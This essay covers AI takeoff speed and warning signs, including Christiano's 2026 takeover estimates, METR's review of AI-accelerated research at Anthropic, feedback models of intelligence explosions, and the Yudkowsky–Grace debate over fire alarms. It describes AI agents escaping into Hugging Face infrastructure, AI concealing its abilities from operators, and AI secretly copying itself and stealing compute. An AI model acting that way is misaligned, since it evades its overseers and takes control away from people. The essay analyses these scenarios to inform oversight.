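In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. He explained the decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), where he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) noted that he had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually.

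Two months later he was more alarmed. He opened his Toronto lectures that November, published by Christiano and Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, by warning that the risk of AI taking over in the next three years is high. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He also saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months, and said that recent events were roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad.

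His figures are estimates of different things. The September estimates assume that people take whatever precautions they are likely to take. In the lectures he said that a takeover would be roughly a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, which he does not expect them to do. The closest match to the September figures comes from a 16 November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He calls all such numbers subjective and does not derive them from a model.

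Two developments in between had changed his mind about the pace. One was AI's performance in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if AI sped up machine learning research in the same way. That research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but AI companies are putting far more money and effort into automating it.

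The other was METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano said he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he called the evidence weak.

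In the Patel interview, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Such a short timeline would be hard to reconcile with his definition of a slow takeoff. If the first one-year doubling of output began at the end of 2028, the four-year doubling would have to have begun by the end of 2024. After two years of ordinary growth, output would then have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Christiano may still be right that weaker systems come first, but the economic warning sign he proposed would probably not come in time. Zvi (2026) records in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano has said his most obvious error was to expect slower progress.

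Other evidence suggests that more time remains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts of AI time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's tests had implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR examined, so both findings could be correct. A model that fails at most long tasks can also speed up research a great deal if people give it short ones.

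### What gradual progress still offers

Even if the visible period lasts only a few years, weaker systems can show what kind of trouble to expect. Christiano regards the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's infrastructure as an example. He thinks it unfolded almost like an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not come to treat people as obstacles and did not aim for full control. Researchers can study this smaller failure, which is the sort Hanson expected to come first.

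They may not have long to use what they learn. In his September statement, Christiano estimated that AI companies could make more progress in algorithms in the six months after fully automating their research than in the roughly nine years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. At that rate, a year's worth of earlier progress would take about 20 days. Weaker systems would still come first, but a public agency that has to give 15 days' notice of a meeting could barely discuss one system before the next replaced it.

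*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the case for a more hopeful combination, in which powerful AI comes soon but improves slowly enough for people to adapt. Christiano doubts that developers can count on slowing down once an intelligence explosion has begun. If a company held back a dangerous system, spies could steal it or the methods for building it, and a less careful group could continue the work. He therefore wants companies to pause progress in algorithms now, until they can protect their systems and secrets.

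Even people who expect more time think there is a substantial chance of having very little. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil gives about 20%. With Erdil's figure, the expected loss from waiting in the earlier example of the $10 billion programme rises to $200 billion, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Even if early work could prevent only a twentieth of the damage, the expected loss from waiting would be $10 billion, twice what waiting saves.

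## The view that the last stage could be too fast for any response

Christiano expects weaker systems to give people at least a short time to prepare. An older idea is that the last stage could end before anyone responds. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as they could keep it under control.

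Good did not work out how fast the explosion would be. Yudkowsky took up that question in the 2000s, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he treated it as a problem of investment and return, asking how much better an AI becomes for a given amount of thought put into improving it. Yudkowsky expects that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson doubts this, but the last stage could be fast even with several projects competing. A fast last stage would take either a threshold above which a small improvement has enormous effects, or feedback, in which AI does the research that improves AI.

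### A small step across a threshold

Yudkowsky's example of a threshold is the nuclear pile that physicists assembled in a Chicago squash court in 1942. In a pile, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, every chain reaction dies out, and one starting neutron leads on average to a total of

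1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1 the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows until something stops it. One more layer of uranium and graphite can make the difference. That is why the almost critical pile that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about in 2021 gave hardly any power, although it contained nearly all the same technology as the critical one.

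Yudkowsky thinks AI could have several thresholds of this kind. One concerns how widely an ability applies. Evolution selected human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains can also build nuclear plants. Since evolution added fairly few genes between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans, Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once. Another threshold depends on obstacles outside the AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little while approval and manufacture take most of the time. Until AI can get past such obstacles, economic growth could look ordinary.

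The threshold that matters most for warning is an AI's ability to conceal what it is doing. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity would have a reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it, whereas one that was sure of hiding everything could act. The weaker system would exist, as Christiano says it must, but people would learn little from it. Yudkowsky allows that a still weaker AI might start avoiding behaviour that its operators dislike. He expects that most operators would take this for a good sign, and that if some of them saw the danger and stopped, someone else would carry on.

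Yudkowsky offers these cases as ways Christiano's inference could fail, but they aren't evidence that AI has such a threshold. A threshold can also be foreseen. As a nuclear pile grows, the reciprocal of its neutron count falls steadily towards zero, and Enrico Fermi's team tracked it closely enough to know roughly which layer would make the pile critical. Someone who judged the pile only by its power would have had no warning. Nobody has shown which quantity to track for AI, and an AI that hid its abilities would make the measurement unreliable.

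### AI that improves AI

Feedback could make progress very fast without any threshold. Let *S* be the level of AI software and *R* the total amount of research so far, and suppose that

*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures how strongly the software level *S* responds to research. When *r* is 2, doubling total research quadruples the software level, and when *r* is 0.5, total research must quadruple to double it. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to *S*.

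To double *S*, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. If the first takes six months, the times in months are:

| Doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
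|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3rd | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 6 | 96 |
| 10th | 0.3 | 6 | 3,072 |
| All ten | 19.8 | 60 | 6,138 |

With *r* = 2, even an endless series of doublings would finish within 20.5 months, including six months for the first. No real system can double forever, but ten doublings would already make the software about 1,000 times better, and the tenth would take only eight days. A government that needed three years to prepare would run out of time even if it began on the first day. After ten months it could see that the second doubling had been shorter than the first, but only about ten months would be left.

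With *r* = 0.5, the same ten doublings take more than 500 years, although AI does all the research in both cases. AI could therefore fully automate its own development without causing an explosion. If *r* is only slightly above 1, growth is explosive in theory but still leaves time to respond. With *r* = 1.1, the whole series of doublings takes about eight years.

### Computing power, experiments and people

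Research probably won't speed up in step with software, because researchers test their ideas by training models, and that takes computing power. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If software doubles while the number of chips stays the same, research runs only about 1.46 times as fast, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the one before. For *r* = 2, this factor is 0.97 instead of 0.71, so ten doublings take 52 months instead of 20, which would leave enough time for a three-year preparation. If *r* is below about 1.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress accelerates only if companies keep adding chips.

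Steps that people carry out can slow research even more. Suppose people do a tenth of the work, such as setting goals and approving training runs, no faster than before. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, research overall goes 5.3 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, research can never go more than ten times as fast as before. Near that limit, better software hardly speeds up research, and even with *r* = 2 each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Experiments that need a fixed amount of time have the same effect.

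Companies can remove human steps, though, and they have a commercial reason to do so. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Human safety checks don't slow the work much. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main platform at any one time in August. Software that reviews their work afterwards flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and only about 50 reach a person.

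An AI could also overcome the shortage of chips. In one scenario that Yudkowsky described to Christiano, an AI builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals the computing power it needs for experiments. These limits would then slow the AI only as long as people controlled the hardware.

### Davidson's estimates from 2023

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) builds many of these brakes into a model of takeoff. The model tracks "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much of it to train as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He expected it to grow more than 5-fold a year between those two points, and possibly 100-fold. The gap would take 5.7 years to close at 5-fold growth and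 two years at 100-fold.

These were his probabilities for the length of takeoff, on the assumption that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff takes less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, if training needs far less computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
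| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower when measured by the automation of AI research rather than of the wider economy, because the measurement starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to automate much of AI research before it could do 20% of the work in the wider economy, so by the time it reached that 20%, it would already be speeding up its own development. In his simulations, this speedup made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

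The last column assumes that the computing needed is 100,000 times lower than Davidson's median. That column probably deserves more weight from anyone who now expects such AI within a few years, since an early arrival would mean that the requirement was low. Davidson called his numbers unstable, and they reflect his beliefs in 2023.

His main reason for expecting a longer takeoff was that AI might be much better suited to some tasks than to others. He estimated that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, most of it on farms, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI might likewise do 20% of today's tasks long before it could do all of them. Much of his evidence for a short takeoff, such as the comparison of human and chimpanzee brains, relies on a single scale of intelligence and so doesn't account for this possibility.

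Davidson also distinguished what AI can do from what people use it for. He expected about ten years between AI's use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%, if AI does what people intend. If AI does not do what people intend, its effects could come very suddenly, once AI systems realized they could take control. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy. On that estimate, large economic effects would probably give some warning, though perhaps only a few years before AI could disempower humanity.

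### Surveys, code and the share of research that AI leads

By 2026 researchers could look for the feedback directly inside the companies, but the best method for measuring it no longer worked well. METR had compared developers' speed on tasks with and without AI. In February METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers were withholding some tasks from the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the experiment likely understated the benefit.

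Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such impressions had been before.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued, largely from a survey of 16 employees, that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its review that May, METR objected that the survey was too small, framed its questions poorly and offered answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. Anthropic's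 evidence therefore did not establish its conclusion, but the conclusion was probably right. METR agreed that the risk was very low because its own later tests showed that the model could not do research on its own in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced about eight times as much code per person as before AI agents could program. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output.

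Kwa estimated how eight times as much code would affect research. He assumed that coding had been half of a researcher's work and that AI did not speed up the other half. In the simplest economic model, output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research per person. Under Greenblatt's rule, that increase would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast if computing power stayed the same.

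The estimate depends on how useful the new code is. AI tends to write longer programs, and people use it for minor jobs they would once have skipped. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, thought the true increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, which would give a gain of 1.6 times per researcher and 1.3 times overall. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from earlier in the year, also put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. All of these figures imply some speed-up, but the lower ones would leave much more time to respond.

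In September Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that had listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI had automated each one. The scale runs from 0, where AI has no part in a task, to 5, where AI does everything without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

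IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method behind the rise from about 1% to 26% that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. By August more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

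A rise that steep is striking even if the levels are rough. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses: companies have no standard way to measure this, and an AI is judging work that AI did. The share also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

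### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. To produce the assessment, METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Zvi, its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and algorithmic progress, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

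The clearest public figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached about 1.2 without AI. METR called the 80% estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

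Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, as expected from the arithmetic on the 26%, and little came from AI working alone. Staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true 12-fold gain would mean an overall speed-up of nearly four times, above METR's whole range. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them quickly and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

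METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. The finding weakens the case for relying on such obstacles to slow progress, but it doesn't show that there are none.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a few cases it had also withheld data from METR as too sensitive. Researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it, and METR's team disagreed among themselves. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, add that the acceleration may be limited to clearly specified tasks that a computer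 can grade, rather than messier work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

The public had less warning than Anthropic did. When analysts left out the newest internal models, they estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 instead of 1.9. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the report understated the acceleration at the time.

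Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. Any warning about feedback faces this difficulty, because the details that would convince a sceptical government could also help a rival company and so shorten the time the warning was meant to provide.

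### Whether the gains compound

An explosion requires AI to speed up research, and the better AI that results to speed it up again. METR's investigation is good evidence that the first part is happening at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence for the second, because the figure of 1.9 compares the average pace over one year with the average pace before it.

An average pace of 1.9 times the old level over the year could have come about in two ways. The pace might have jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, for example because staff adopted a new tool. Or it might have climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 over the year. The following year would bring 1.9 years of progress at the old rate in the first case, and 3.7 in the second if the climb continued. METR lists signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which points towards the second case, but the public cannot examine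 that evidence.

The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the trend will continue, but the index covers only a few months, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. Even if all the research were automated, whether progress then accelerated would still depend on *r*.

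## The view that signs will appear but nobody will agree on them

When METR examined Anthropic, even the researchers who saw the private data disagreed about what it meant. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of difficulty in a 2017 essay, which argued that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. He expected signs to appear, but he thought people could always dispute them, so anyone who waited for general agreement would wait too long. His argument concerns the time people need to agree, which is *a* in the formula for response time.

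### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky took the idea from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, although the smoke became thick enough to make the students cough. Of the students who each sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it.

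Three people should be more likely to report smoke than one. If each had behaved like a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

The actual rate was 38%. Eight groups make a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Of the 24 students in those groups, one reported the smoke within four minutes and two more did so later.

Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look frightened of something harmless. Each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. He notes that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because nobody will think them foolish for it.

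He suspects that many people who say they are too uncertain about AI to act are really worried about how acting would look. To check, he suggested imagining that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and thought a certain policy was the right response. If someone with that same estimate would easily support the policy in that world but hesitates in the real one, something other than uncertainty about AI is holding them back.

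### Why no milestone would settle the matter

Most experts judge how close a breakthrough is by what they know themselves, but its date depends on the people who know the most. A researcher who cannot see how to build AGI therefore has little evidence about whether a better-informed group can. Yudkowsky argued from the cases of Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi that even the best-informed people can be wrong until shortly before they succeed.

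Experts also judge by how hard their work feels. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes until one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. But people at the frontier always work on what is barely possible, so their work will feel as hard a year before AGI as it did decades earlier.

He also argues that the first impressive things AI does will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose experts list 100 tasks and expect each to take 20 years, while the true times range evenly from 0 to 40 years. The experts are right on average, but AI will still do five of the tasks within two years, and critics can fairly say that each was easier than it looked. If progress is twice as fast, the true times range from 0 to 20 years, and AI will do ten of the tasks within two years.

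Seeing AI do a single task in that time favours the faster world by only 2 to 1, but tracking the whole list and seeing AI do ten of the tasks favours it by about 8 to 1, if the tasks are independent. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works well against any one milestone but less well against a long list.

A reader of the essay compared the resulting uncertainty to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. Yudkowsky expected much the same of AGI forecasts, because after each breakthrough nobody would know how many more were needed.

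Leading researchers had said in print that they would be convinced AGI was near only when they could see how to build it with their current tools, stopped finding their own work difficult, or met an AI that seemed intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky objected that these things would happen only once AGI had all but arrived. He was wrong about conversation, because ChatGPT could talk sensibly about most subjects by the end of 2022 and most researchers did not conclude that AGI was here, though one later reader of the essay asked whether they should. The sign came early enough to be useful, but it did not lead researchers to agree that AGI was near.

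### The question that silenced a panel

Yudkowsky also believes that most confident statements about when AGI will arrive aren't based on any model of progress. At a conference, he heard a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was very far off, though two kept quiet. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

Nobody answered at first. Then two panellists tentatively offered predictions. One was that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was that AI would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which a recent system had scored between 50% and 60%.

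Yudkowsky concluded that people who cannot say what AI will be unable to do in two years should not be sure about ten. That doesn't necessarily follow. Climate scientists can be surer of the trend over thirty years than over two, because short-term variation matters less over a long period. But the panellists' silence suggests that they had not thought about which events would prove them wrong, and people who haven't done that are unlikely to recognize a sign when it comes.

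Yudkowsky's other evidence was a survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine learning conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and together they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, which looks like nearly the same event, and they gave 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as proof that the researchers were guessing. A milder explanation is that the second group, who first gave dates for several particular occupations, including one they expected to be especially late, may have put "all occupations" later still to be consistent.

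### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay but rejected its account of fire alarms, first citing evidence that people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm added, a person alone got up at once to investigate, while people sitting among calm actors stayed where they were. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and the alarm.

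This evidence is thin. The psychologist who did the rerun never wrote it up, and the Manchester alarm may have come too late. But Grace only needs to show that an alarm doesn't reliably get a hesitant group to act, and a few clear cases are enough for that.

Grace thinks that when alarms work, they do so in several ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and make an unbearable noise. Schools and employers have often ordered everyone to leave when one sounds, so nobody has to decide. An alarm also gives a cautious person something to point to besides their own judgement. Each of these can help a little or a lot, and people worried about AI already have some equivalents. For example, they can cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But not everyone would call a 5% chance agreement that the danger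 is serious.

Grace also argues that people regularly act on evidence that others still dispute. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. A few people also raised concerns about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Their concerns led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them until the end. The bombing of Hiroshima may be the nearest thing to a fire alarm in history, but it did not make the right response obvious to everyone. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

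One critic responded by citing COVID-19, Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster and climate change, all cases in which people had evidence of danger but did too little in time. These examples are compatible with Grace's, which show that concern can build up without a fire alarm, but they also show that it often builds up too slowly. Grace suspected that for AI, too, by the time everyone was ready to act, it would be too late.

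### Whether embarrassment is the cause

Grace also doubts that people in groups hold back mainly because they fear looking frightened. In an earlier study by Darley and Latané, people heard what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure in another room. Those who believed nobody else could hear were much more likely to help than those who believed others could, and on average they took less than a third as long to react. But the listeners could not see one another, so they had little reason to fear one another's judgement.

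The students who ignored the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire, and did not report hiding their fear. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Groups were also slower to notice the smoke. Students alone typically noticed it in less than five seconds, while the first person in a group took 20. People may not know their own motives, but the groups may also have been pooling their impressions. If three people each doubt that the smoke means fire, ignoring it may be reasonable.

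Grace prefers a broader explanation, that people find it hard to do almost anything conspicuous that the rest of a group is not doing. Walking out of a room is partly an invitation to follow, and it is painful if nobody does. The remark "I'm just unreasonably cautious" could test this explanation against Yudkowsky's, because someone who says it while leaving admits to being afraid but asks nobody to come along. The remark should make leaving harder if people mainly dislike looking afraid, and easier if they mainly dislike giving an invitation that others may refuse. Grace guesses, only from intuition, that it would make leaving easier.

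The difference matters because an invitation is easier to accept once someone else has accepted it. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, the first of 100 people leaves a building unprompted, the second leaves after seeing one person go, the third after seeing two, and so on. Everyone gets out without an alarm. But if the second person needs to see two people go instead of one, only the first leaves. Concern can spread as Grace describes, but whether it does may depend on the few people most ready to act.

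Grace therefore advises people to voice their worries, to respond kindly when others do, and to build alarms if they think alarms matter. People install fire alarms and decide how everyone should respond to them long before there is a fire. They could likewise agree on if-then rules for AI, based on measurable benchmarks, and publish how close AI has come to each threshold. Writing such a rule years ahead doesn't make anyone look frightened, and neither does following it later.

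### What became of the signs people named

Several people named signs in advance. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue played its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter concluded that chess did not require thought after all. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year. Yudkowsky drew much the same lesson, which was sound because Deep Blue's methods were of little use for anything else.

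The case of Go is less clear. Yudkowsky wrote that people had once expected a computer victory at Go shortly before AGI. One reader asked who had said so. Another replied that Go had been on their own list, and that the computer's victory had made them far more worried. Yudkowsky himself thought that AlphaGo relied on fairly general methods, and took its success as a sign that human learning was easier to match than he had believed. Hanson considered it an advance no bigger than others in the history of computing.

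Most experts seem not to have been alarmed when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That summer, a few months after the match, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 80 AI experts when AI would be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Inverse reported that none expected it within ten years, and 92.5% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never happen. They were right that it would not happen within ten years, so staying calm about Go was not obviously a mistake.

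The panellist chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit into the bag because it is too large", a person knows at once that "it" means the trophy. Soon after the panel, a paper reported scores of up to 70%. In early 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 raised the best score for a language model from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%. The panellist's prediction held for the two years it covered, but other models reached 90% before the end of 2019. Some of the test's designers later accepted that AI had beaten it, but denied that doing so required common sense.

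Etzioni published his own list in 2020, in an article for MIT Technology Review. He called his signs "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. He left out Go, because he credited AlphaGo's success to the people who built it, and he left out the full Turing test, because an AI that could pass it would already be at human level. These were his canaries, and how far each had fallen by December 2026:

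| Canary | What AI can do | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | People still supervise and set the overall direction |
| Cars drive themselves as well as people do | Waymo has sold rides without a driver since 2020, now in several American cities | The cars keep to areas that the company has prepared |
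| AI does a doctor's whole job | In a 2024 Google study, a chatbot diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than family doctors did | The consultations were by text, and doctors still treat the patients |
| A voice assistant holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Chatbots have done this since about 2022 | Whether they understand what they are talking about |

None of Etzioni's warning signs, or "canaries", appeared on a particular day. The sign about driverless cars had looked especially distant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's self-driving project, as expecting these cars to join the roads slowly over 30 to 50 years. The sign about conversation appeared within three years of Etzioni's article.

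Etzioni expected that after a canary fell, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. But he chose as canaries abilities that he thought only a very capable AI would have. Anyone who picks a sign faces a trade-off. A modest ability can appear long before broadly superhuman AI, but sceptics can easily explain it away. An ability that would convince nearly everyone may not appear until there is little time left.

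### Choosing signs by what they make possible

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose better warning signs. Experts list the milestones on the way to an event that people want warning of, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers. They then draw a map in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. The canaries, or warning signs, are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that block the way to something important.

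Cremer and Whittlestone want to ask experts only about what they know. Machine learning researchers would describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists would describe human capacities that machines lack. The organizers would turn the answers into milestones. A government could then watch a few areas closely. For example, if better software for detecting emotion in text would make it easier to manipulate voters, regulators could monitor its development before anyone used it in an election.

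This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about overestimated difficulty, because a canary is chosen for what it leads to rather than how impressive it looks. Programming would have qualified as a canary, because an AI that writes good code can help with most other AI research, but chess probably would not have, since Deep Blue's methods led to little else. However, the map's arrows are guesses about technology that does not exist yet. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that such maps are hard to draw, and they offer only a prototype with illustrative examples. Even with a good map, people could still argue about whether a canary had been reached.

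### What AI researchers would accept as a sign

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 what would show that AI was about to speed up its own development. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and personal contacts. One person coded the themes in the answers.

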